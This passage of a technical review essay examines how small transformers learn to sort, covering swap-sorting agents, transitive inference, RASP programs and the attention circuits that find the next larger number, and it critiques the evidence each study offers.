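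| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate agents | 76.2% | 94.0% | 76.8% | 92.5% |
| Random descent | 45% | 82% | 31% | 61% |
| Random swap | 20% | 40% | 14% | 29% |

The agents clearly prefer large gaps. The evidence is stronger for lists of eight, where the top-1 match is about two and a half times the baseline, than for lists of six, where the top-2 figure is only 12 points above it. The comparison is also conservative, because some of the real agents' scores are out of order and a solver that ignored the scores would match the agents' largest gap less often than 45% or 31% of the time.

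When the trained agents don't take the largest gap, they take the second largest more often than a random choice would. An agent that followed the largest-gap rule on some lists and picked a random descent on the rest would have to follow the rule on 57% of lists of six and 66% of lists of eight to reach the observed top-1 figures. Its top-2 match would then be 92% and 87%, while the trained agents reach 94.0% and 92.5%. This difference would be expected if the trained agents follow something like the largest-gap rule but use gaps slightly different from the measured ones.

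Other rules could produce a similar match. An agent that always swapped the descent with the largest left item would often choose the largest gap too, because a large item tends to be well above its neighbour. Bhalla and colleagues didn't compare the largest-gap rule with any such alternative. They also didn't change the scores inside an agent to see whether its choice of swap changed, so the evidence that the scores drive the choice remains correlational.

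### Why an imperfect scale can sort perfectly

Almost all the length-6 agents above width 16 sort perfectly, yet their scores put 13% of pairs in the wrong order. This would be impossible if the proposed circuit were the whole mechanism.

Suppose each token has one fixed score, and the agent always swaps the pair with the largest gap, meaning the left token's score minus the right token's. Suppose the scores wrongly rank 1 above 2 and 5 above 6, but rank all other pairs correctly. On the list 2 1 3 4 5 6, the only correct swap is the first pair, but its gap is negative because 2 has a lower score than 1. The gap between 5 and 6 is positive, so the agent swaps those two and makes the list worse. Every other way of getting two or more pairs wrong also causes a failure on some list. A single reversed pair is harmless if the two tokens are neighbours in rank and their scores are nearly equal.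 When only that pair is out of order, its gap is slightly negative but can still be the largest, so the agent can still make the correct swap.

An agent that sorts perfectly in this way must therefore order at least 14 of 15 pairs (93%) correctly for lists of six, and 27 of 28 (96%) for lists of eight. The actual averages are well below that, at 87% for lists of six and 78% for lists of eight. The length-8 average also includes agents that are only nearly perfect, but this can't explain the length-6 average. Typical accurate agents must depart from the simple circuit, and they could do so in several ways without losing accuracy.

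The position term is the most likely cause. If the raw score is an order score plus an amount that depends only on the position, softmax turns that amount into a fixed multiplier for each position. The values and the linear layer can cancel the multiplier by using a smaller coefficient wherever the multiplier is large. The network would then compare the tokens correctly even though its last row looked partly out of order, so it could do badly on both internal measurements despite having a perfect token order.

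The score that the last position gives to its own item might also behave differently from the others. Gatmiry and colleagues saw something similar in preliminary runs of their list-writing transformers. Position embeddings led to more complicated algorithms, in which each token attended to itself in a way that was hard to interpret but necessary for accuracy, and this was part of the reason they left the embeddings out. In a list of six, five of the 15 pairs include the last item. If its score carried no information about its rank, about half of those five pairs would come out wrong. That is 17% of all pairs, more than enough to account for the observed 13%. In a list of eight, the same defect would make only 12.5% of pairs come out wrong, so it couldn't explain the whole 22%. The network would need another way to compare the final two neighbours, and it has one, because the last item helps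 determine the query and so influences every score in the row.

Many of the misordered pairs may also not matter on the lists where they occur. Only five of the 15 pairs in a list of six are neighbours, and a wrong comparison between neighbours does no harm as long as some correct swap has a larger gap. In the invented row earlier, item 5 scores below item 3 even though 5 3 is a descent, and the rule still picks a correct swap. This can explain perfect accuracy only if the error disappears once 5 3 is the only descent left. That can happen if the other terms in the raw score make the scores depend on position and on the last item.

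Two checks could distinguish these explanations, using only the scores that Bhalla and colleagues already compute. If positions are responsible, subtracting from each raw score the average for its position over all lists should reduce the errors. If the last item is responsible, leaving it out of the comparison should bring the length-6 figure close to 100%.

They also report that agents with a better order measurement tend to have a better swap measurement (r² = 0.56), and suggest that one could serve as a proxy for the other. But both measurements come from the same row of scores. A position term that the network cancels later would lower both, so their correlation would not be evidence of the order the network uses.

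### What extra width changes

For length-6 agents trained for ten million swaps, accuracy levels off at an embedding dimension of about six, while the two internal measurements keep improving until about 30. This difference is the basis for the paper's title claim that a higher embedding dimension creates a stronger world model.

The first of these figures is close to the width of five that the clean circuit needs, though this may be a coincidence. The second needs explaining, because an agent of width six already sorts well without the additional 24 numbers.

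Extra embedding dimensions may make it easier to keep tokens and positions apart. In a narrow network, token and position embeddings share a few dimensions, so a query that responds to a token's rank will probably also respond to its position. The network can correct for this later, as described above, but the scores become harder to interpret. With more dimensions, training can find a direction for rank that hardly overlaps with the positions. On this account, wide and narrow agents might have the same token order, which would just be easier to see in the wide ones.

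Bhalla and colleagues write in their conference abstract that "model size improves interpretability in addition to performance". The measurements support this claim better than the one in the paper's title.

Among agents with near-perfect accuracy, the order measurement at the smallest widths averages close to 50%, which is what random scores would give. But these agents sort well, and information about the arrangement can reach their output only through the attention weights. One possibility is that the scores form a rising scale in some agents and a falling scale in others. A perfect rising scale gets 100% on the order measurement and a perfect falling scale gets 0%, so an even mixture would average 50%. Bhalla and colleagues write that agents select "the most positive or most negative difference", which suggests that both directions occur, but their definition of the order measurement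 doesn't correct for direction. This explanation would make it odd that nearly all the wide agents have rising scales. Publishing the measurement for each agent instead of the average would show whether the direction varies among the narrow ones.

Width may also have affected training. All the agents had the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and a rate that suits a network of width 64 may not suit one of width 4. The wider agents could have clearer scores because they were further along in training. Extra width has the opposite effect in transformers that write out the whole sorted list, so the result is not a general law about width.

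### The failures of narrow networks

Bhalla and colleagues see a "local greedy trap" in their narrow agents, and they take it as a sign that the agent has no coherent global order and relies on local differences. Greed alone can't explain the trap, because a greedy solver that swaps only descents can't get stuck.

Their successful circuit, however, is just as greedy and local. It picks the largest difference between neighbouring scores and never looks further ahead. The difference between the two groups of agents must therefore lie in the comparisons or in how the network reads them out.

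A solver that tried to reduce the number of descents might well choose the wrong swap on the list 2 4 1 3, which has one descent. The correct swap gives 2 1 4 3, and the other two give 4 2 1 3 and 2 4 3 1. All three results have two descents, so the count would not help the solver choose between them. Bhalla and colleagues give no evidence that their agents count descents, and comparing neighbours directly would be easier for the one-layer network.

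A single misjudged pair can trap a network in a loop. In the earlier example, the network that never swaps 4 with 3 gets stuck at 1 2 4 3 5 6. It must swap something, so it might swap 5 with 6, giving 1 2 4 3 6 5. It then detects the descent 6 5 and swaps the pair back. If it always takes its most probable swap, it repeats these two moves until the limit of 1,000, and the inversion count alternates between one and two. During training, agents sample swaps from the policy's probabilities, so they would sometimes escape such a loop by chance.

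The narrowest agents may instead fail because they lack room to represent positions. An order score takes only one number, but computing all the neighbour differences for six items takes four more for the positions. An agent of width 2 or 3 might represent the token order correctly and still be unable to keep the five swaps properly apart.

Most agents wider than 16 still fell short of perfect accuracy on lists of eight, so limited capacity can't be the main problem at that length. The improvement with longer training suggests that many of them hadn't finished learning. The low-accuracy agents' scores put only 57% of pairs in the correct order, not much better than chance. Even so, 54.1% of their swaps were of pairs with one of the two largest score gaps, compared with 29% for random swaps. These agents seem to act partly on score gaps without having learned the right scores, which points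 to faulty comparisons.

Bhalla and colleagues give examples of the trap but don't report how often it occurs. A more systematic study would collect every case in which an agent swaps a pair that was already in order. If the same tokens kept appearing, the agent would be getting particular comparisons wrong, but if the errors clustered at certain positions regardless of the tokens, the fault would more likely lie in the readout.

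## How a network can build one order from pairwise comparisons

Any two items can be adjacent in a list, so agents trained on the swap task can learn every comparison directly. Their success doesn't show whether they could infer a comparison left out of training. Psychologists test this ability with a task called transitive inference, which several research groups have recently given to transformers. The experimenter teaches that A comes before B and that B comes before C, then asks about A and C. A table of learned comparisons has no entry for A and C, but a network that gives each item an order score can answer by comparing their scores.

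Papers on transitive inference call the taught pairs "adjacent" because the two items are neighbours in rank, such as 3 and 4. In the swap task, adjacent items are neighbours in the current list and can be any two items, such as 5 and 2. To avoid confusion, this section calls the first kind rank neighbours and the second kind list neighbours.

Three items make a poor test, because A always comes first and C never does, so a learner can order A and C correctly without using B. As *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains, the psychologists Bryant and Trabasso avoided this problem by using five items and teaching children the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE. They could then ask about B and D, each of which had come first in one taught pair and second in another.

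People and many animals do better on pairs that are further apart in rank, which is called the symbolic distance effect. Acuna, Sanes and Donoghue (2002), in *Cognitive mechanisms of transitive inference*, found that people also answered faster when more items lay between the two. Chaining the taught facts together would take longer for such pairs, so the result suggests that people use a single representation of the whole order.

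### The minimum-norm argument

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives a mathematical reason why a network trained only on rank neighbours should arrange its symbols along a line. Suppose symbol i has the embedding hᵢ, and the network reads a score from it along a fixed direction w of length one:

sᵢ = w · hᵢ

The network places i before j when sⱼ − sᵢ is positive. Training covers only rank neighbours and requires their scores to differ by at least a margin γ:

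sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Many sets of embeddings satisfy these constraints. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training, should favour the set with the smallest sum of squared lengths, ‖h₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ‖².

To find that set, we can split each embedding into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. Its squared length is sᵢ² plus the squared length of the perpendicular part. The constraints involve only the scores, so the perpendicular part increases the norm without affecting whether the constraints are met. It is therefore zero in the smallest solution, and all the embeddings lie on one line. The constraints also ensure that the scores rise with rank.

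All the gaps must then shrink to γ. Singh shows this by shifting blocks of scores, but there is a shorter proof. The solution with the smallest norm has an average score of zero, and for such scores the sum of squares equals the sum of the squared differences between all pairs, divided by n. Each difference is a sum of gaps, so narrowing any gap wider than γ reduces the norm. With six symbols and γ = 1, the scores are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and their squares sum to 17.5.

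The proof assumes a single scale, so it doesn't explain why a transformer, which can process two symbols jointly, would compare them through one. Scores on a single scale always give a consistent order, so a network that correctly orders every pair of symbols adjacent in rank also correctly orders all other pairs, with or without weight decay. In this setup, weight decay only removes whatever the embeddings contain besides the score.

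The argument also doesn't explain why the gaps at the two ends of the line were wider than those in the middle in Singh's trained networks. Singh attributes this to each end symbol appearing in only one constraint, which lets it drift outwards more easily. But the optimisation already includes that difference and still gives equal spacing. Moving each end score in the example outwards by half a unit would raise the sum of squares from 17.5 to 23.

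Wider gaps at the ends do appear in models that balance errors against the size of their weights instead of having to meet a fixed margin. Cheng and Lippl (2026) analyse such models in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. For five items, one setting of their formula gives scores of 0.91, 0.36, 0, −0.36 and −0.91, so the outer gaps are 0.55 and the inner ones 0.36. Narrowing a middle gap moves several items towards zero, while narrowing an end gap mainly moves one, so compressing the middle reduces the weights more. Singh's networks also trained on a loss without a fixed margin, which makes this a more plausible explanation of the stretching.

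### When a network prefers a score to a table

Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, address the question that a fixed readout leaves out. Their theory covers networks that can use both scores and table entries. In the form that Cheng and Lippl give it, the output for items j and k is

f(j, k) = rⱼ − rₖ + tⱼₖ

where each item has one score r and each pair has its own table entry t. A positive output means that j ranks higher. An additive network has only the scores, and a fully conjunctive network has only the table. Most networks lie somewhere between these extremes, and a "conjunctivity factor" from 0 to 1 measures where. Cheng and Lippl give a value of about 0.15 for a standard network with one hidden layer.

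Training never changes the table entry of a pair it doesn't include, so the answer for that pair depends on the scores alone. Although the table could handle all the training pairs, keeping the norm small moves part of each comparison into the scores, because the norm depends on squared values. Producing an output of 1 from a single number adds 1 to the sum of squares, while producing it from two halves adds only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In this model, the scores come out in the correct order whenever the conjunctivity factor is below 1.

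This result assumes that the network's internal representations stay fixed and only its readout learns. Lippl and colleagues found that networks that also learned their representations often generalised poorly. Training still kept the norm of the hidden weights small, but the networks learned a local code without transitivity. Since transformers also learn their representations, small weights alone don't guarantee that a transformer will form a single order.

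### A line that appears and then fades

Singh tested the prediction on one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters, using orders of 10, 15 and 20 symbols. With 15 symbols there are 14 pairs of rank neighbours, which make 28 training questions when each pair appears in both directions. The other 182 questions were the test.

The networks answered the training questions correctly almost from the start. Accuracy on more distant pairs rose later, as the embeddings moved closer to a line. With 15 symbols, when test accuracy peaked, the symbols' positions along the main axis of the embeddings had a correlation of 0.96 with their true ranks. The networks also gave more confident answers for pairs further apart in the order, which is called the symbolic distance effect.

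With further training under the same weight decay, both the test accuracy and the line deteriorated. This is hard to reconcile with the minimum-norm argument, since continued training with weight decay should strengthen the line if the line is the preferred solution. Singh notes that the argument describes only the best solution, not the path training takes. Singh also took all the measurements at the point of highest accuracy on the test pairs, so they show that a network can pass through a line-like arrangement, but not that training normally ends in one.

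Singh did not alter the embeddings to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence linking the line to the network's answers is correlational. Good performance on new pairs doesn't show that a network uses such a line either. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found several different solutions among networks that had learned transitive inference, in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*.

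### Orders stored in the weights and orders given in the input

Whether a transformer forms an order at all can depend on where it gets the comparisons. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to compare seven images. In one condition, the images and their order stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store the order in its weights. In the other, every input used a new order and listed every pair of rank neighbours with the correct answer before the question. In both conditions, the training questions were only about rank neighbours.

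The networks that stored the order in their weights correctly answered questions about unseen pairs and showed a clear symbolic distance effect. The networks that received the pairs in the input answered correctly when the queried pair was in the input, but were at chance on unseen pairs of middle items. They did better than chance when a question included the first or last item, because the first item is listed only as the larger of a pair and the last only as the smaller.

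These networks had learned to match and copy. Heads in the first layer linked each answer to the pair before it, and heads in the second layer matched the queried pair and copied its answer. Geerts and colleagues tested this by ablating the second-layer heads. One head was essential even though it did little matching. When they kept only that head and one other, accuracy depended on how strongly the other head attended to the matching pair.

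The architecture could do more than match and copy. When training also included questions about distant pairs, the networks learned to answer them from the input, though without a symbolic distance effect.

One network also made transitive inferences without training on any ordering. It was trained on linear regression, where each input gave examples of a new linear function and the network had to predict the next value. When tested on orderings without further training, it answered questions about unseen pairs, showed the distance effect and had no match-and-copy circuit.

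This makes sense because each input represents a pair as the numbers for the first item followed by those for the second. A linear function of such an input adds a contribution from the first item to one from the second, with no term for their combination. A network that fits a linear function to the listed pairs must therefore give each item a score, as in the additive case of Lippl and colleagues.

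| Training | Unseen pairs of middle items | Distance effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed order, rank neighbours only | Above chance | Yes |
| New order in each input, rank neighbours only | Chance | No |
| New order in each input, all pairs | Above chance | No |
| Linear regression only | Above chance | Yes |

The swap task is most like the first row, because its ranking of the symbols never changes and no list includes the answers. A sorting network could therefore plausibly contain a token order.

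### Ready-made ranks and step-by-step search

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two procedures for transitive inference that should produce opposite patterns of behaviour.

One way a network can order items is to work out every item's rank in advance, then compare two ranks when asked about a pair. Noise is less likely to reverse a large difference in rank than a small one. If the noise in that difference is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the network correctly orders two items d ranks apart with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3, accuracy rises from 63% for adjacent items to 98% for items six ranks apart.

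The other procedure starts at one of the two items and follows the listed pairs from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the other item or the end of the order. If it reaches the end first, the other item must lie in the opposite direction. This works for an order that the network has never seen, but the search gets longer with distance. In an order of nine items, it takes an average of 2.5 steps at distance two and 3.5 at distance six. If the number of steps is limited, accuracy falls with distance.

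Russin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers that could both learn an order during training and work out a new one from pairs listed in the input. The networks first practised on many orders, with the pairs in the input and with written reasoning steps. They then learned one fixed order of seven items, using only questions about items next to each other in the order. When tested on this order with no useful information in the input, the networks were more accurate on pairs of items that were further apart. With new items and a list of pairs in the input, their accuracy fell with distance and they used more reasoning steps for items further apart. Forty people who took an equivalent test showed the same two patterns.

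The researchers then tested networks that had seen one order much more often than any other. At every layer, they erased the direction in the internal activity that encoded an item's rank in that order. Direct answers about the order became much worse, while answers reached by reasoning from the input were largely unaffected. Ablating two attention heads that read the listed pairs had the opposite effect. This is stronger evidence than items lying along a line in the embeddings, because it shows that the networks used the rank direction to answer.

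These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a network needs weight decay to form an order. Singh reports that small networks never organised without it, but Russin and colleagues found the rank direction after initial training that used none. That training also included distant pairs, so the comparison is not exact.

The two procedures can compete during learning. When the researchers disabled the input-reading heads while a network learned the fixed order, it later did better on unseen pairs from that order. Apparently, a network is less likely to store the ranks when it can find answers another way. Networks trained on 100 orders of the same items tended to store ranks when a few orders dominated the training data, and to reason from the input when all the orders were about equally common. The swap task has only one order, and its input has no comparisons to search through, so a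 network is more likely to store ranks than to reason from the input.

### Withholding a pair from a sorting network

Researchers could apply the same logic to swap sorting by preventing two tokens from ever being list neighbours during training, then testing whether the network can compare them. If the network has learned an order score, it should be able to, because the other comparisons have already fixed both tokens' scores. If it has learned a table of pairs, it should guess, and the guess should vary with the seed. Across several such pairs, a network with an order score should also prefer the correct order more strongly when the tokens are further apart in rank.

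Few pairs are suitable. Neighbours in the order don't work because only comparing them directly reveals which is higher. A network that never compares 3 with 4 can learn only that both are above 1 and 2 and below 5 and 6. Pairs that include the smallest or largest item are also poor choices, for the reason that led Bryant and Trabasso to use five items. That leaves three pairs in a list of six (2 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 5) and ten in a list of eight.

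Suppose the researchers choose 2 and 5. The original training method cannot use any list that starts with 5 ahead of 2, because the two must be adjacent before they can be swapped. Of the 720 arrangements, 240 have 2 ahead of 5 with at least one item between them. Each of these can be sorted in the fewest possible swaps without making 2 and 5 adjacent, but an untrained agent makes many wrong swaps and would soon bring them together. The environment would have to block any swap that would make them adjacent.

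The network would then never see 5 ahead of 2. It would also never see 5 in the first two positions or 2 in the last two. If it failed on 1 5 2 3 4 6, the cause might be the unfamiliar position of 5 rather than a missing comparison. The lists 1 3 5 2 4 6 and 1 4 5 2 3 6 are better tests because the network has seen both 5 and 2 in the positions they occupy there.

This would be easier without reinforcement learning. Researchers could train the network on individual lists with the correct swaps marked, leaving out every list in which 2 and 5 are neighbours. 480 of the 720 arrangements would remain. The results would show how the architecture generalises, but might not show what the original agents learn from their rewards.

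Even a correct swap could be misleading, because the network might choose 5 2 by ruling out the other pairs. A better test compares 1 3 5 2 4 6 with 1 3 2 5 4 6, which differs only in the order of 2 and 5. For each list, the researchers would measure how much the network prefers the third swap to the first, which involves 1 and 3 in both lists. If the network uses an order score, this preference should be stronger when 5 comes before 2. The difference could go either way if the network uses a table, so the test needs many seeds. Ten table-based networks would all show the predicted difference by chance in about one in a thousand experiments.

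Success with one withheld pair would still be less demanding than classic transitive inference. If the pair is 2 and 5, then 5 is the larger item in three of its four remaining comparisons and 2 in only one, so a simple tally would give the right answer. This tally is a kind of order score, but it doesn't require the network to link a chain of comparisons. Withholding all three suitable pairs would leave only comparisons between rank neighbours among the middle items, much as in the classic task. It would also shrink the training set, since only 180 of the 720 arrangements keep all three pairs apart.

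The architecture affects what a success would mean. In the one-layer agents of Bhalla and colleagues, a token's raw score doesn't depend on its neighbour in the list unless that neighbour is the last item, so these agents have little capacity to store a full table of pairs. They might pass the test only because they are nearly additive. The test would be more informative on a network with an extra layer that can process two neighbours jointly. Researchers could also vary the width of this network. Wider networks should do better on the withheld pairs if extra width strengthens the token order, and worse if it mainly makes memorising easier.

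## How transformers sort when they write out the whole list

A swap agent only has to find two neighbours in the wrong order, and the environment keeps track of the rest. Researchers have also trained transformers to read a list and produce the whole sorted version without that help. Checking pairs of neighbours is no use here, because the next item in the sorted list can be anywhere in the original.

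### Counting smaller items or finding the next larger one

One way to sort the list 27 4 31 12 is to count, for each item, how many of the others are smaller. The counts are 2, 0, 3 and 1, which are also the items' final positions if the numbering starts at zero. Another way is to write down the smallest item, 4, and then repeatedly write the smallest item that is larger than the last one written. That gives 12, 27 and 31, and the list is complete when no larger item remains.

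Both methods depend on the order of the symbols, but they require different information about the list. Counting requires a summary of the list for each item, its rank among the items present, and one wrong comparison puts an item in the wrong place. The search also has to read the whole list, but it can continue from the last item written, so it doesn't require the list's length or how much is already sorted. Some wrong comparisons also don't affect its output. After writing 4, for example, the network can still correctly write 12 next even if it misorders 27 and 31, as long as it places 12 before both.

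However, a fixed order score for each token isn't enough to find the next item. After the network writes 4, it has to attend more to 12 than to 27, but after it writes 12, it has to attend more to 27. Attention therefore has to depend on the current item and the candidate together. It also has to change abruptly just above the current number, which makes close numbers difficult to separate. When the current item is 12, the network must reject 12 and accept 13, even if their embeddings are similar.

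The form of the output favours one method or the other. If the network fills in every position at once, it has to find the item of each rank using only the position's number, which calls for counting. A network that writes one item at a time, as language models do, can read the previous item and search upwards from there.

### The counting program

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) wrote the counting method as a program in RASP, a language they designed so that each operation matches something a transformer can do. `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that pass a test, much as attention does. Then `aggregate` averages the marked values, so marking 10 and 20 gives 15, and `selector_width` counts the marks. Other operations work on each position separately, like the blocks of neurons between attention layers.

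For each item, the RASP program marks all the smaller items and counts them. It then copies the item to the position whose number equals that count. This takes two layers with one attention head each. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of working transformers.

Attention computes averages, so the head has to count indirectly. It attends equally to the k smaller items and to a marker at the start of the list, with a value of 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. The average is 1/(k+1), which is 1/3 for item 27, and the next block of neurons converts this to the count of 2. Counts get harder to distinguish as lists grow, since 1/50 and 1/51 are much closer together than 1/2 and 1/3.

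Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers to sort a list by filling in all positions at once. Networks of the size the program needs averaged 99.8% accuracy, but their attention did not match the program's. Networks with only one layer still averaged 99.0%. For comparison, removing a layer cut accuracy at reversing a list from 99.9% to 23.1%.

The one-layer sorters spread their attention fairly evenly over the list. Weiss and colleagues concluded that they had probably learned a bucket sort, which counts how often each symbol of the alphabet occurs and uses the totals to determine the symbol at each position. If a list contains two a's, one b and one c, the third position in the sorted list must hold b. This method summarizes the whole list without using attention to compare items. The order of the alphabet would have to be stored in the block of neurons that processes the totals, so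 researchers would not find it in the attention scores.

Networks trained on the right answers alone had learned something other than the counting program, but networks could also learn that program. When Weiss and colleagues trained two-layer networks to reproduce the program's attention patterns as well as the right answers, the networks reached over 99% accuracy with similar patterns.

### Programs recovered from trained networks

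*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn? (2023)* conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a restricted form of RASP solves the task at every length. This pattern would make sense if the successful networks contained such programs, but it doesn't show that they do.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first rewrite a trained transformer as a program in their own variant of RASP. The rewriting is exact if linear operations can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its internal numbers. They then use ablation to remove every part of the program that the output doesn't depend on. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. They accept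 a program if it gives the same complete output as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

One study included sorting among its tasks. Its network had one layer, one attention head and a width of 256, and it wrote the sorted list one item at a time. After training on lists of up to 50 different numbers, drawn from 150 possible values, it sorted lists of 51 to 150 numbers with 100% accuracy.

The recovered program searches for the next larger item. At each step, attention is strongest for numbers slightly above the current one and weakens for larger numbers. This produces a mixture of the remaining items in which the smallest usually has the most weight, and the block of neurons then picks the item with the most weight. When no larger number is left, attention becomes diffuse, and the same block converts the resulting mixture into an end marker.

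Huang and colleagues trained ten such networks with different seeds. All ten sorted longer lists, and the method recovered similar programs from all of them. The final version of the published program matched its network's output on 90% of lists, so it is a good but incomplete account of what the network does.

The program is five lines long, but one line uses a table with more than 22,000 entries, one for every combination of current number and candidate. Having few lines therefore doesn't imply that a program represents the order compactly.

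### Attention to the next larger number, then copying

Callum McDougall had found much the same mechanism in 2023 by examining the weights of an even simpler transformer, with one attention layer and no blocks of neurons. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) followed how the mechanism develops during training. Their standard network has two attention heads and sorts lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50.

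Two tables describe each head's behaviour. The query-key circuit gives the attention score for each pair of current number and candidate, and the output-value circuit shows how attending to a number changes the score of each possible output. In McDougall's account, the query-key circuit directs attention to the next larger number, and the output-value circuit copies that number to the output.

At first, the two heads did the same job over overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers between them, each copying only certain parts of the range. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting.

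The gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists help explain the split. If the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, the attention score has to drop enough between 12 and 15 for 12 to get clearly more attention. A head that covers a short stretch can make its scores fall more steeply. When the researchers trained on lists with smaller average gaps, the stretches were shorter. The average gap multiplied by the steepness (relative to the overall size of the scores) stayed close to 0.5 while the average gap varied about tenfold. The researchers did not test whether changing the steepness inside a trained network would change its errors as predicted.

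### Simpler solutions and gaps in the order

The average gap in the standard lists was 4.7. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with wide gaps until the average was 2.2, the network's heads at first divided the numbers between them, but this division then disappeared. One head came to copy all the numbers. The other attended to the same numbers but lowered their output scores, a behaviour called copy suppression that researchers had first identified in the language model GPT-2.

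Ablating the head that works against the right answer left accuracy unchanged and made the network slightly less confident, so this head seems to make small adjustments to the scores. The variety of gaps also affected what the heads learned. Among training sets with similar average gaps, those with the least varied gaps left one head almost switched off, those with more varied gaps produced copy suppression, and those with the most varied gaps produced vocabulary-splitting.

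To judge which solutions were simpler, the researchers estimated the local learning coefficient. This measures how quickly the set of nearly equally good parameters shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters around a solution whose loss, the error that training minimises, is within ε of the solution's own. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

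where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. If the loss grows as w² in a single parameter w, the acceptable range is 2√ε wide, so λ is 1/2. If it grows as w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means a broader valley and, in this sense, a simpler solution. In practice, the researchers sample parameters near the trained ones and measure how much the loss rises on average.

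The coefficient fell when the heads divided the numbers, and it fell much further in the network that ended with copy suppression. The division also appeared without weight decay, but was weaker and noisier. Urdshals and Urdshals take this as evidence that networks prefer simpler solutions even without a penalty on large weights. The estimates are better for comparing stages of training than as exact values, because λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training never quite reaches. The researchers also tested only three seeds of the standard network.

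The network trained on small gaps was simpler than the standard network, as measured by its lower coefficient, but it did not generalize better. Each network did much worse on the other's lists, and the simpler network's performance dropped more.

The standard network's query-key circuit also gives direct evidence about the token order. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the relevant part of the table into nine regions. Four cover long jumps, each of which made up less than half a percent of the training cases. One of these four never occurred in training, and the average loss in the other three was between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with at most 0.04 in the five common regions. In two of the four rare regions, attention on average rose with the size of the candidate, when it should have fallen.

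A network with a consistent ranking of all 51 numbers would not fail in this way. This one seems to have learned to compare numbers reliably when they are a little above the current one, and much less reliably when they are further away. Its comparisons are local in value, even though it reads the whole list rather than just two neighbouring positions.

### One stage or two

A transformer with two attention layers can find the next larger number in two ways. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, the networks that could still sort had what the researchers call a single-stage solution, and those that could not had a two-stage solution.

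In a single-stage network, the first layer attends most strongly to the next item but also gives noticeable weight to several larger ones. Sometimes it gives the most weight to the wrong item, but the network still writes the right one. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore suggest that attention selects a set of candidates and the blocks of neurons choose among them.

In two-stage networks, each attention layer's role depends on the gap between the current item and the next. When the gap is 1, most of these networks still pick the correct next item without the second attention layer. As the gap widens, the first layer attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the items already written, neither of which contains the next item.

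To test this division, the researchers redirected attention in 23 two-stage networks that sorted 32 numbers drawn from 512. The first layer can affect the output directly or by changing what the second layer attends to. In one intervention, they forced the first layer to attend to a chosen item but kept the second layer's input unchanged, so only the direct route was affected. In the other, they forced the second layer to attend to the chosen item. They then counted how often the network wrote that item.

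Redirecting the second layer worked almost every time, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first layer's direct route worked only when the gap was small, and had almost no effect by a gap of 20. Its results also varied widely between seeds. At a gap of 1, both interventions succeeded on about 20% of inputs, so either layer could determine the answer for those inputs. This is stronger evidence than the attention patterns alone, because the output changed with the intervention.

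| | Single-stage | Two-stage |
| --- | --- | --- |

| Candidates in the first layer, at the training length | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Candidates in the first layer, at eight times that length | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Correct positions in 32 shuffled consecutive numbers | 89% | 100% |

The table counts a candidate as any item with an attention weight above 0.04. The last row comes from networks trained on lists of 32 numbers drawn from 256. A fully consecutive list has an expected frequency of about 10⁻³⁹ in that training data. Small gaps become common in longer lists, because the average gap between neighbouring items, for K numbers drawn from 1 to N, is

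(N + 1) / (K + 1)

The average gap between neighboring numbers in the sorted list is about 15 when the list contains 16 numbers out of 256. When it contains all 256, the gap is 1 and every list is a shuffled run of consecutive numbers.

### Searching within a window

At ordinary gaps, the second layer of a two-stage network attends most to the correct next item about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first layer. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer helps by passing on a rough upper limit for the next item.

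Researchers set the current item to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer then usually favoured an item between 250 and the forced number. This item rose with the forced number but levelled off at about 300. The pattern didn't hold for forced numbers very close to 250, where the first layer often picks the next item itself.

With such a limit, the second layer only has to order the candidates inside a window. Within that window, its scores changed smoothly with the candidate's size, while the first layer's scores were noisy across all 512 numbers. The researchers conclude that the second layer doesn't need a correct ranking of the entire vocabulary.

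The networks can't freely use the order of the whole list, even though correct comparisons between close numbers are enough to fix it, just as comparisons between rank neighbours are in transitive inference. When the researchers left a wide empty interval after one item, every network worked up to a certain gap and then failed abruptly. Networks trained on longer lists, where wide gaps are rare, failed at smaller gaps. A single scale should make distant numbers the easiest to tell apart, so this result suggests that the networks don't use one to search.

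The networks that generalised best to longer lists were therefore the ones that accurately compared values separated by the small gaps found in long lists, not the ones with the most global ranking.

### What decides between the solutions

A small change in the spread of the starting weights determined which solution the networks learned. Gatmiry and colleagues drew the starting weights of both layers from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. When they raised the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013, all of the networks became two-stage. When they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012, none did.

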